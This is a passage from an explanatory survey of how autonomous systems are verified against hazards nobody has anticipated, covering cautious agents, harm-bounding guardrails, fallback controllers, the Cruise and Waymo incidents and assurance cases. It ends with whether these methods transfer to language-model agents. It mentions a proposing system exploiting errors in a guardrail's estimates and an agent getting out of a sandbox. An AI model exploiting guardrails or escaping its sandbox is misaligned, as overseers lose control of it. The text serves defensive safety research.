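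Their safety theorem, by contrast, covers the agent's whole lifetime. Take an event that has never happened, such as the car driving into deep water. The agent's set of models must include a copy of the true environment that differs in one respect: after this event, every reward is zero forever. Until the event happens, the copy predicts exactly what the true model predicts, so no observation can count against it. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the kept models. Any action that would cause the event then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent chooses another action or lets the mentor decide. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

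(1 − β) / w,

where w is the prior probability of the copy.

The designers do not need to describe the event, or even think of it, because the argument works for every event that a program can recognise within certain limits of time and memory. But the argument requires a very high threshold, β. If w is one in a million and the designers want at most a 1% chance that the agent causes the event, β must be at least 0.99999999. With β at 0.95, the formula guarantees nothing unless w is above 0.05. Cohen and Hutter suggest that the mentor could make all the decisions at first, which would raise the probability of the true environment and, with it, that of the copy.

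The theorem also does not distinguish good first-time events from bad ones. A very pessimistic car would treat its first snowfall as a possible disaster. Parking until the snow melted would earn little reward, so the car would probably call on the mentor. Once the mentor had driven through snow and still earned a reward, the car would discard the model that predicted disaster.

### The price of a complete list

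Everything so far relies on the realisability assumption, which is that the true environment is among the agent's models. "Unknown unknowns" in the paper's title therefore means possibilities that the designers have not thought of but that the agent's models contain. A short list such as the one for the flooded street does not meet the conditions of the safety theorem. If the real hazard is a fallen power cable in the water, none of the three models contains it. More data does not help either. After the drone's three sudden drifts, "dented blade" alone had a probability above 99%, so an agent with β at 0.95 would have planned only for a dent.

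Cohen and Hutter avoid this by making the set enormous. It could contain every environment that a computer program can simulate, which would make the assumption very weak. But no computer can work out the probabilities for such a set. Even a hundred yes-or-no doubts about a street give about 10³⁰ models. Cohen and Hutter accept that the agent is feasible only when its models are very simple, and hope that people will find good approximations. Designers must therefore choose between a set that is too large to compute with and one that may leave out the true environment. An approximation would also need its own proof that it keeps the improbable models on which the safety theorem relies, because a program that drops models to save computation would drop those first.

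### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use pessimism to check actions that another system proposes. Suppose there are several theories and one of them is right. If every theory puts the risk of an action below 1%, the true risk is below 1%. But when there are many theories, rejecting any action that even one of them rates as too risky would rule out nearly everything, so the paper weights each theory by how well it fits the data.

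Its simplest rule is to multiply each theory's probability given the data by the probability of harm under that theory, and pick the theory with the largest product. For driving slowly through the flood, the two probabilities might be as follows.

| Theory | Probability | Harm according to the theory | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow water | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Deep water | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.0014 |
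| Road washed away | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.027 |

"Road washed away" has the largest product, so the rule gives a bound of 90%. A guardrail that rejects any action with a bound above 5% would reject this one, although the average probability of harm is only about 3%. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than this bound. They do not determine how much data is enough, and the proof assumes that the observations are independent and come from one unchanging distribution.

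A second rule works without that last assumption. It keeps a theory if the theory's probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones. The bound is the highest probability of harm among the theories it keeps. With α at 0.05, the rule drops "road washed away", because that theory's probability of 0.03 is less than 0.05 times the combined probability of 1. The bound is then 2%, and the guardrail allows the car to drive through. With α at 0.02, the rule keeps the theory and the guardrail rejects the action. If α is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ.

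Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. The machine explodes and ends the game if a pull pays out too much, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. There are 1,024 possible theories of how the levers pay, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about one in 20,000. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the player rarely set off an explosion but earned little. With moderate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. With large values, it usually underestimated the danger of levers that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The experiment thus gives little reason to prefer the cautious theory to the average, unless safety matters enough to justify rejecting almost every action.

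A limit on the risk of each action can also leave a high total risk over many actions. In the experiment, even a guardrail that used the true theory let the player die often when it allowed a 10% risk per pull. If every pull carried that risk, a game of 25 pulls would end in an explosion 93% of the time.

The bounds also depend on realisability, which means the true theory must have a prior probability above zero. Otherwise the guardrail may settle on a theory that predicts ordinary observations well but is wrong about harm. Bengio and colleagues list further open problems, including how to find the cautious theory quickly and how to stop the system that proposes actions from exploiting errors in the estimates.

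*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, proposes a "Scientist AI", trained to predict rather than to pursue goals, which could serve as the guardrail. It also proposes letting the guardrail refuse to judge an action whose premise has too low a probability under its model, because conditional probabilities are undefined when the condition has a probability of zero. This helps when something happens to which the model gave almost no probability, provided that refusing leads to a safe default.

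Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, instead prove a limit on the chance that training produces a predictor that repeatedly underestimates harm in a coordinated way. Their guarantee is relative to what the available data support, and they leave open whether the data are sufficient to recognise the hazards. They also exclude harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data, such as taking the raised edge of a hole for a bag. The newer theorem therefore does not replace the 2024 bound for unfamiliar surroundings.

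### Asking for help

A system that asks a person for help does not need a model of every hazard, but it must recognise when to ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study this problem without Bayesian inference in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. If μₜ is the chance that the agent avoids catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before, then its chance of surviving T steps is the product μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T. When each μₜ is 0.9999, the chance of surviving 10,000 steps is only 37%, so it is not enough for an agent to be right on average.

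They assume throughout that what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. If situations x and x′ are a distance d apart, copying the mentor's action from x′ in x may lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × d, for some fixed L. Even with this assumption, their first result is negative. In general, an agent must either keep asking the mentor at a constant rate or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could avoid it with certainty. Their positive result also requires the mentor's behaviour to be simple enough for an algorithm to learn in a setting without catastrophes. The agent then asks the mentor for help when a situation is too unlike those it has already asked about. As the planned number of steps grows, the share of steps on which it asks and its total extra risk over the mentor's both approach zero.

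The agent does not need to know L or which features make situations similar, but its input must contain such features. If a camera produces the same picture for a hole and for a bag, the distance between them is zero, and the agent will copy what the mentor did for the bag. The theorem also assumes that the mentor is always available and answers at once. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) sets the same goal, that the agent should avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor. An agent that meets this goal still faces any dangers the mentor fails to avoid.

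It also matters whether people act in the system's place or only watch and step in. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may fail to recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even though they would never have carried it out themselves. A remote assistant who only confirms a car's plan is more like an observer who can step in than a mentor who drives.

### Backup controllers and filters

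Engineers can often verify a simple controller much more thoroughly than a complex one. In the Simplex architecture, the complex controller drives the car as long as the simple one could still bring it to safety, and a switch hands control to the simple one just before that stops being true. Suppose the simple controller can only brake in a straight line. Braking at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s, it needs 40 metres to stop. If the switch checks the gap ahead every tenth of a second, the car can travel 2 metres between checks, so the switch must hand over control as soon as the gap falls below 42 metres. Engineers then have to verify only the switch and the simple controller, even if the complex one contains a neural network that nobody understands.

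However, the 42-metre figure depends on a belief about the road. If the car can brake at only 2 m/s², it will hit a stationary obstacle at about 15 m/s.

A filter leaves the complex controller in charge but blocks any command that would lead to an unsafe state. The guardrails of Bengio and colleagues work the same way. A filter can be strict or lenient, but it cannot be perfect if it has to check arbitrary computer programs. Suppose some programs are dangerous, others are not, and the difference lies in what they do. According to *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), no algorithm can then block all the dangerous programs and only those. A car's filter has an easier task because it checks a few speeds and steering angles against a model of the next few seconds. Even if it is exact for that model, it can still make mistakes on the street when the model is wrong.

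Designers also have to decide what happens when the filter blocks every command. In the slot-machine experiment, the game ended. But doing nothing has consequences for a car travelling at 20 m/s, so "no action" has to mean a specific behaviour, such as braking in its lane.

Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor that detects that a vehicle no longer slows down as quickly as its requirements demand. The vehicle could brake earlier from then on, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions, but the monitor alone cannot determine which it should do. Suppose the car brakes at 2 m/s² and can detect obstacles up to 50 metres ahead. Driving at no more than about 14 m/s would let it stop in time, as long as its braking gets no worse. That is reasonable if the cause is a patch of ice, but risky if the brakes are failing. Stopping at once deals with failing brakes, but in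 a tunnel or on a bend the next driver may run into the car. Leahy and colleagues note that researchers have done less work on how to specify reasonable behaviour when the desired behaviour is no longer possible. Without such a specification, a verifier has nothing to check the fallback against.

### The Cruise collision, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It also hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. The law firm examined what Cruise had told the authorities. Cruise hired the engineering consultants Exponent to examine the technical causes.

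Exponent found that the software had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before the impact, as Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports. It also concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident. According to Carrier Management (2024), the car's left wheel ran over the woman before the car stopped, and at that point it could have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. Instead, it began to pull over. The table compares what the software represented at that moment with the facts, including details from Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

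| In the software | In the street |
|---|---|
| Another object had hit the side of the car | The car had hit the woman with its front |
| The car still had to reach the lane beside the kerb | It was already in that lane |
| No pedestrian to track | The woman was under the car, and a side camera showed her feet and lower legs until the car finally stopped |

Pulling over makes sense after a minor side collision, because a car that stays in a traffic lane may cause another crash. A verifier who checked only whether the software chose the prescribed fallback for a side collision would have found no fault. The car detected the collision but then chose the wrong response, and that choice relied on the same perception and location software that had just gone wrong.

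The software could not see the woman, but it had evidence against moving because it had tracked a pedestrian into the space in front of the car and then lost her. With the losses from the night scene, where hitting a person counts as 1,000 and an unnecessary stop as 5, staying put is better whenever the chance that somebody is under the car exceeds 0.5%. Losing track of a person just in front of the bumper should raise the chance far above that. The software would not have needed to identify the type of collision to follow a rule that forbids the car to move until it has accounted for every pedestrian it was tracking.

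California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it said, Cruise had not disclosed that the car dragged the woman. In a safety recall that followed, Cruise changed the software so that a car would remain stationary after a collision of this kind. Koopman (2024) adds that Cruise dismissed many of its leaders and then cut 24% of its workforce. The software change directly addresses this accident, but always staying put can also be dangerous.

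### The San Francisco power cut, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Videos showed several of Waymo's driverless cars standing in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing, according to *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but sometimes requests confirmation from a person at the company. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but so many requested confirmation at the same time that requests piled up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

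By this account, the software was largely right about the street. A dark traffic light calls for a four-way stop, and the power cut was not an unknown unknown, because the company had planned for it. The fallback, which was to request confirmation, relied on the false assumption that somebody would answer soon. That assumption had held in smaller power cuts, and Waymo had introduced the requests out of caution when its fleet was new.

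Suppose 50 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 100 a minute. If 80 requests arrive each minute, cars hardly wait. If 150 arrive, the queue grows by 50 a minute, and after 20 minutes a new request has to wait ten minutes. Tests with a few cars at dark junctions would have found no problem, because each car's behaviour was acceptable and the delay came from many cars requesting help at once. Waymo's account gives neither the number of requests nor the waiting times, so outsiders cannot tell how far demand exceeded capacity.

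Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, and warns about robotaxis losing contact with their remote assistants. The same event can therefore leave cars needing help and unable to get it. Stalled cars also blocked one another. A commentary from Stanford CIS notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent.

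Waymo suspended its service that evening, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. Mission Local (2025) reports that the fleet was on the roads again by Sunday afternoon. The company then began an update that tells the cars when there is a regional power cut, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, and said it would improve its emergency procedures. The update reduces the cars' requests for human confirmation but depends on accurate information about the power cut. It also lets the cars make more decisions on their own in conditions where a person used to check them, so a verifier should examine those decisions again instead of relying on the record of decisions that people confirmed.

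### When caution costs more than it saves

The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, but the Waymo cars did harm by doing so. Neither "stop when in doubt" nor "clear the road when in doubt" is safe as a general rule. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose in 2026 compares the predicted harm from an action with the predicted harm from withholding it. This comparison requires a model of what the default does in the situation at hand, and that model has the same gaps as any other.

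Too much caution can be self-defeating, even in simple settings. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which an agent that always assumed the worst did more harm than good. This is why their own agent plans only for the worst of its credible models.

The loss caused by caution also depends on how often a system is in doubt. The novelty detector described earlier raised 50,090 alarms in a million situations, and only 95 of them were correct. If a car makes an emergency stop after each alarm, at a loss of 5, the false alarms add up to a loss of about 250,000. The stops are worthwhile only if the 95 correct alarms prevent an average loss of more than 2,600 each, which is over twice the loss from hitting a person. If the car slows a little instead, at a loss of 0.05, that threshold falls to about 26. Slowing prevents less harm than stopping, but it gives the sensors time for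 another reading, and the car can still stop if the doubt remains.

A loss of 5 per stop holds only if the other cars keep moving. When one car stops in its lane, traffic can usually go around it, but a hundred cars that stop in the same district may keep an ambulance from getting through. Engineers who set the threshold for a single car will underestimate the loss from stopping whenever one cause makes the whole fleet uncertain at the same time.

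## How can a safety argument state its own doubt?

Proofs, road tests, novelty detectors and fallback rules each support part of the claim that a car is safe, and each has its own assumptions. Before a company releases the car, somebody has to judge whether together they are enough. An assurance case puts the grounds for that judgement in writing. *Uncertainty Entangled; Modelling Safety Assurance Cases for Autonomous Systems* (Mjeda and Botterweck, 2020) describes its usual parts as a safety goal, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. The case also lists its assumptions. Engineers often call an assurance case about safety a safety case. A small part of a safety case for the night scene might look like this.

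| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car stops for pedestrians on city streets at night |
| Argument | It stops if it detects the person in time and the brakes then work, so the engineers support each of these separately |
| Evidence | Results from 40,000 test images, and measured braking distances |
| Assumptions | The test images resemble the streets, and the road is not icy |

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that testing alone is not enough for critical systems that must fail at most once in a billion demands, because no practical test can show such a low rate. The assurance case must also demonstrate near-complete understanding of how the system works and what could go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning at present, because developers arrive at a neural network by experiment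 and cannot follow its internal workings. They prefer to trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards. But they concede that a car's guard usually needs machine learning too, to perceive other road users, so the assurance case must still include a claim about a learned component.

### Assurance uncertainty

Burton and colleagues (2026) use the term "assurance uncertainty" for doubt about the assurance case itself. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, express it as a gap between two failure rates. If a system fails s of n tests, the case relies on

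s/n ≈ Σᵢ P(i) F(i),

where P(i) is the probability that input i occurs in the operational design domain, and F(i) is 1 if the system violates its requirement on that input and 0 if it does not. The left side is the measured rate and the right side is the rate in operation. Assurance uncertainty is not knowing how far apart they are.

Burton and colleagues trace this uncertainty from the complex environment, through imperfect observation of it, to the system's own models. In the night scene, nobody can list everything that may lie on a road, so the engineers collect images without knowing exactly what to include. The cameras then record some objects poorly, and the people who label the images make mistakes. The network learns from these images, and the engineers test it on similar ones. A network that detects 99% of the pedestrians in its test set may do worse on the street because of a problem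 at any of these stages, and the 99% figure would not reveal the problem. The tests may also measure the wrong thing, because they count correct labels when the requirement is that the car does not hit anyone.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic, a formalism developed by Audun Jøsang, gives engineers a way to calculate with such doubts. Instead of a single probability, each claim gets three numbers between 0 and 1: belief b that it is true, disbelief d, and uncertainty u. They always add up to one. With r observations for the claim and s against it,

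b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

With no observations, u is 1. After four successes and no failures, b is 0.67 and u is 0.33. To turn the three numbers into one expected probability, engineers divide u according to a base rate a, usually one half:

E = b + a u.

They can also calculate an interval for the success rate, which is wide when u is large.

In the example from Burton and colleagues, a system passes 39,800 tests and fails 200, a success rate of 99.5%. Because there are so many tests, u is only 0.00005. But some of the labels may be wrong, and the tests may not represent real conditions. Subjective logic handles this by "trust discounting". If t is the belief that the evidence can be trusted, the new values are

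b′ = t b, d′ = t d, u′ = 1 − t + t u.

Both belief and disbelief shrink, and whatever they lose becomes uncertainty. With the two doubts included, the expected success rate from the same test results falls from 99.5% to 98.76%, and the lower confidence limit falls below the target, so the evidence no longer supports the claim.

Burton and colleagues do not show the intermediate steps, but the figure follows if the belief is 0.99 for one doubt and 0.995 for the other, which makes t about 0.985. With these values, the lower end of the 95% interval drops from 99.4% to about 96.3%. The interval is as wide as it would be with about 131 fully trusted tests. Running four million tests instead of 40,000 would hardly narrow it, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the labels and the choice of tests. Having a second team check the labels would help more.

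### Where the figures for doubt come from

The test counts are measurements, but the belief that the tests are representative is largely a judgement. Even a supplied figure can be ambiguous. If a supplier reports 99.5%, engineers may read it as a belief of 0.995, or as a belief of 0.99 with an uncertainty of 0.01, which has the same expected value. In the example, the first reading gives 99.0% and the second 98.76%.

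The base rate matters even more. With a base rate of one half, trust discounting amounts to

E′ = t E + (1 − t) × 0.5.

This is the formula that Ord and colleagues used for doubt about a proof, with the success rate in the untrustworthy case set at 50%. If the engineers set it at 90% instead, the result is 99.4%, and the doubts barely matter. The test data give no reason to prefer either value.

Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, show how to turn a verbal judgement into numbers. Their example is software that recognises road signs for construction sites. It found 500 signs and missed 10, but this result assumes that the camera works and the weather is within the specification. They have no measurements for these assumptions, so they judge them "very likely true with high confidence" and look up the corresponding values on a fixed scale, which gives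 a belief of 0.874, a disbelief of 0.051 and an uncertainty of 0.075. The three decimal places come from the scale and don't make the judgement more exact than the words.

They also need to know how the system performs when the assumptions fail. They suppose that they have no information about this and set u to 1. For the claim as a whole, they then report an expected value of 98% and a lower limit of 89.6%. The 98% is surprising, because it is as high as if the assumptions certainly held. It depends on a base rate that the method calculates from the other inputs, and which here is close to the software's measured performance under good conditions. With 50% for the case where the assumptions fail, the ordinary law of total probability gives

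0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5 ≈ 93.6%,

where 0.911 is the expected probability that the assumptions hold. A reader who saw only the 98% would be misled. The lower limit at least shows that something is missing.

The engineers must also decide which doubts apply to which evidence. Herd and Burton lower a network's measured detection rate from 98% to a cautious 94%, partly because the number of tests was limited and partly because the network's stated probabilities are slightly inaccurate. They reason that inaccurate probabilities may lead to wrong classifications. But the test had already counted those, so part of the reduction may count the same errors twice.

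Herd and colleagues conclude from an earlier critique by Graydon and Holloway that no formalism can guarantee the confidence it computes. Herd and Burton say that researchers still need to check empirically how well the calculated intervals match the real uncertainty. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can also manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. Until somebody has checked the intervals, the method is more useful for finding which doubt matters most than for deciding whether a car is safe enough. In the example with 40,000 tests, any reasonable base rate leads to the same advice about checking the labels and the choice of tests.

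### Arguments that list their own refutations

A reviewer cannot tell from an uncertainty of 0.015 what might be wrong, so many assurance cases also list defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim or the argument for it may fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a video of the car failing to stop for a pedestrian. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, for example because the engineers may have tested an earlier version of the software.

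The search for defeaters is central to Assurance 2.0, a method for building assurance cases. Its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), compares this search to the search for hazards in a critical system and recommends it to counter confirmation bias, since people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that such a case is incomplete until the team has refuted each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Herd and colleagues add that arguments in the method should be as deductive as possible, so that most of the doubt lies in the evidence and assumptions, where a reviewer can find it.

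Waymo bases its decisions to release software on a safety case. Such a case might include the claim that the company's cars cross dark junctions safely because a person confirms the decision when necessary. An undercutting defeater would be "A large power cut may make hundreds of cars request confirmation at the same time." This removes the reason to expect a prompt answer, though it does not imply that the cars will crash. Such a surge in requests happened during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. A team that had written down this defeater beforehand would have had to calculate how many requests its staff could handle.

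In a purely verbal argument, a defeater either refutes a claim or leaves it unchanged. Some methods instead let it lower confidence in the claim by degrees. *Certus* (2025), a language for calculating confidence in assurance cases, treats defeaters as premises that count against a claim and checks that every formula a user writes obeys 12 rules for them. An older method counts the defeaters that a team has eliminated. If the team has eliminated three of five, the confidence is "3/5", but Herd and Burton stress that this does not mean a probability of 60%. A team can also raise this ratio without making the car safer. For example, if it adds 15 trivial defeaters and refutes them all, the ratio rises to 18/20.

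*Defeater Cards* recommends recording why the team included each defeater, what it assumed, how severe the consequences could be and, above all, why it dismissed any defeater, so that a later reviewer can question the dismissal. Compiling such lists by hand is slow and error-prone, so *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) tried using a language model to propose defeaters.

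### Refutations nobody has thought of

A list of defeaters contains only what somebody has thought of, so refuting every item does not show that the list is complete. In an illustrative assurance case for toy cars that carry rubber ducks, Mjeda and Botterweck assign a belief of 0.9 to the statement that all mitigations "are identified and are sufficient". No test of the toy cars could establish that all mitigations have been identified. This is the difficulty with unawareness again. An engineer can know that she has probably missed something, but she cannot refute it without knowing what it is.

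A team can estimate how many defeaters it has missed by having two groups search independently. Suppose the first group finds 40, the second finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second group found 60% of the first group's defeaters. If it also found 60% of all defeaters, there are 30/0.6 = 50 in total. The groups have found 46 between them, so about four are missing. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way. But the method assumes that all defeaters are about equally easy to find. Defeaters that people with the same training tend to overlook will be missing from both lists, and the real total is then higher than 50.

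An assurance case can best answer this objection by making a claim about what happens when its assumptions fail, whatever the reason. Herd and colleagues call this a resilience claim, and their example is that the system detects any violation of its assumptions and switches the function off. Engineers can support such a claim without listing every possible violation. They can test whether the car still stops safely when the camera fails, the map is wrong or the brakes are weak, and they can add a second safeguard that does not rely on the first. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend layering safeguards this way, with simple, well-understood ones last.

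The traffic-sign example shows how much resilience can contribute. With nothing known about resilience, the expected value was 93.6%. It would rise to 95.6% if the software never missed a sign while the assumptions held. It would rise to 97.6% if the engineers instead left the software as it was and showed that the system stays safe in 95% of cases where the assumptions fail.

Still, the evidence for a resilience claim comes from failures that someone chose to test, and a new kind of failure may also disable the safeguard. Cruise's car had a fallback for collisions, but it relied on the same perception software that had just misread the accident. Resilience therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. An unlisted hazard causes harm only if it also gets past safeguards that engineers designed without knowing about it, and a reviewer can ask how much those safeguards share with the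 system they protect.

### Updating the case during operation

New defeaters keep appearing after release, and an assumption that was true at first may become false. In 2015 Denney, Pai and Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, which engineers revise throughout a system's life. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, describe one way to automate part of this revision. They attach each safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold, to a particular claim. Crossing the threshold counts as evidence against that claim.

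Such an indicator can respond to causes that nobody listed, as long as engineers thought to measure the effect. If the claim is that the car brakes at 5 m/s² or more and the car brakes at only 2 m/s², the indicator registers a violation whether the cause is ice, worn brakes or something no engineer has considered.

In Herd and Heinemann's example, a simulated car detects traffic cones at roadworks. In earlier tests, it had found 2,334 cones and missed 106. During the drive, the indicator checks ten video frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the car misses at least half the cones within a certain distance. After each group of frames, the method combines the new evidence with the old, then moves some of the belief in the claim to disbelief in proportion to the evidence of violations. Confidence therefore falls immediately when the detector fails, but recovers slowly afterward.

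This rule deliberately departs from Bayesian counting. Suppose a detector that has passed 39,800 of 40,000 tests fails in five of the next ten frames. Adding these to the count lowers the expected success rate only from 99.50% to 99.49%, a poor response to a detector that has started failing half the time. The rate barely moves because Bayesian counting treats the new frames as coming from the same conditions as the old ones. If the failure rate were still 0.5% and the frames independent, five failures in ten would have a probability of less than one in a billion. A Bayesian who had given even a one-in-a-million chance to a change in conditions, after which any failure rate was equally likely, would now be about 99% sure that conditions had changed. (Successive frames are not independent in practice, since a single hidden cone can affect all of them.) Herd and Heinemann's rule reacts quickly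 without a model of such changes, but its result is better understood as an alarm level than as a probability that the car is safe.

Their experiment used a simulator, which records where every cone is and can count the ones the car missed. On a real street, a missed cone goes unrecorded unless another sensor or a person detects it. The car could count uncertain classifications instead, but a network can assign high confidence to a wrong classification. The published procedure also counts a frame without any cones as a success, so a long drive on a road without cones would raise confidence in cone detection. Herd and Heinemann note that thresholds may need a lot of tuning, and they want to drop the assumption that successive groups of frames are independent.

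Indicators can be wrong, like any other part of the argument. Herd and Heinemann mention work by Ratiu and colleagues, who add "meta-indicators" that check the indicators and can also cast doubt on the case. Somebody then has to decide whether the meta-indicators are reliable.

### A system that re-verifies itself

Leahy and colleagues would like the system itself to work out how far its original verification still holds when its surroundings differ from those in which engineers verified it, or when learning has changed it. It should then respond, for example by warning its users. To do this, it needs a description of its own verification that it can reason about, including which requirements depend on which assumptions. More ambitiously, they suggest a system that re-verifies itself by running new simulations or tests, though they point out that somebody would then have to verify the re-verifier.

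Suppose a car measures that it now brakes at only 2 m/s². Its re-verifier finds and rechecks every claim that assumed 5 m/s². The car must now drive more slowly to stop within the distance it can see, so it limits its speed. If the re-verifier missed a claim, the car would keep relying on a guarantee that no longer applied. A second program could look for missed claims, but it might contain errors too, and so might any program used to check it.

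Engineers can stop this regress for software errors. The re-verifier does not have to change when the driving software does, so they can verify it thoroughly once, before release. They can also make the part they need to trust very small, because a simple program can check a proof even if finding it took a complicated one. If the car accepts a new guarantee only after a fixed, verified checker has approved each step of its proof, errors in the proof-search program can cause delay but not a false guarantee.

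The checker cannot establish that the proof's model matches the real street. A re-verifier that runs simulations needs a model of the surroundings, and it usually has to build that model from the same sensor data as the driving software. If the car mistakes the raised edge of a hole for a plastic bag, its re-verifier may simulate thousands of encounters with bags and report no problems. More layers of re-verification do not help if they all use this model. The engineers need evidence from another source, such as a different sensor, reports from other cars or a person who inspects the road.

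### What standards and regulators ask for

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, is organised around the safety case. According to Mjeda and Botterweck, who wrote while the standard was still a draft, a company must argue convincingly that it has done enough testing, but the standard does not prescribe how much. For unknown hazards, UL 4600 provides long lists of prompts, such as whether the developers have considered black ice. Developers must consider some of the prompts, while others are only examples. The prompts let a company learn from surprises that others have already had, but they cannot include a hazard that is unknown to everyone. After release, companies use safety performance indicators to check whether the claims still hold. Some indicators are early signs, such as a rise in uncertain classifications, and others are outcomes, such as the number of accidents.

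ISO/PAS 8800 concerns the safety of AI in road vehicles. Before its publication, Herd and colleagues expected it and ISO 21448 to be a starting point for structuring a safety argument. But they report that neither industry nor researchers agree on which methods are sufficient to evaluate such systems. A company that follows the structure of these standards may therefore still have to defend its choice of evidence.

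The IEEE's project page still lists P2817, its guide to verifying autonomous systems, as a draft. *IEEE Guide for Verification of Autonomous Systems* gives this year as the expected publication date. The guide is meant to help users design a verification process that suits their system and resources. It covers how to combine verification with fault management and with checks during operation. Because it offers recommended practices, following it does not by itself mean that a developer has met a fixed limit on the risk from unknown hazards.

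In June 2026, the United Nations forum approved global rules for automated driving that are closer to binding law. They combine a safety case from the manufacturer with monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use. Reporting lets a regulator compare incidents across companies and notice a hazard that each company has met only once. It works only if companies disclose what happened, and California's regulator said Cruise did not fully do so.

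## Do these methods carry over to language-model agents?

A language model is a neural network trained first to continue text and then to follow instructions. It becomes an agent when a program lets it use software tools, returns the results as text and repeats this until the task is finished. An agent asked to repair a faulty program may read files, search the internet and edit the code without a person choosing the steps. It therefore counts as an autonomous system, but it lacks several things that the methods for cars and satellites depend on.

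A company can restrict its cars to certain streets and weather, but a general-purpose agent has to handle whatever people type and whatever it finds online. Nobody has a list of the states it may meet, let alone the transition probabilities between them. The satellite agent kept its beliefs in a form that a model checker could read. A language model has no such record, so "belief" here means a claim that the agent writes in its reasoning and treats as true when it acts.

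A language-model agent's environment also includes other agents, which may respond to its actions. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many accidents happen when every component works correctly but engineers have drawn the boundary of the system too narrowly and missed an interaction. They expect AI to add to this problem because abilities such as natural language embed it more deeply in people's work than its designers may anticipate.

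### What engineers can still prove

Dennis and colleagues could test their satellite agent on every combination of perceptions. For a language model, a single perception may be a page of text. If the page has 1,000 words or word fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible pages. It is therefore infeasible to prove by exhaustive checking that the agent never makes a choice it believes to be unsafe.

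Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested made approximately rational decisions given its own estimates of its chances of success. The decisions were still poor because the estimates were too optimistic. The cruise control had the same weakness, since its proof covered the choice but not the belief about the gap ahead.

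Engineers can also prove properties of the ordinary software around the model. For example, they can prove that a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running the agent, blocks every connection to the outside. The proof holds whatever text the model produces, as long as the engineers have configured the sandbox as the proof assumes and have not overlooked a way out. Proving that an agent's effects on the world are acceptable, as "guaranteed safe AI" proposes, would take far more. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such proposals speculative, and the AI developer Anthropic wrote in a set of sketches for safety arguments that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is "probably infeasible".

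### Knowing when not to answer

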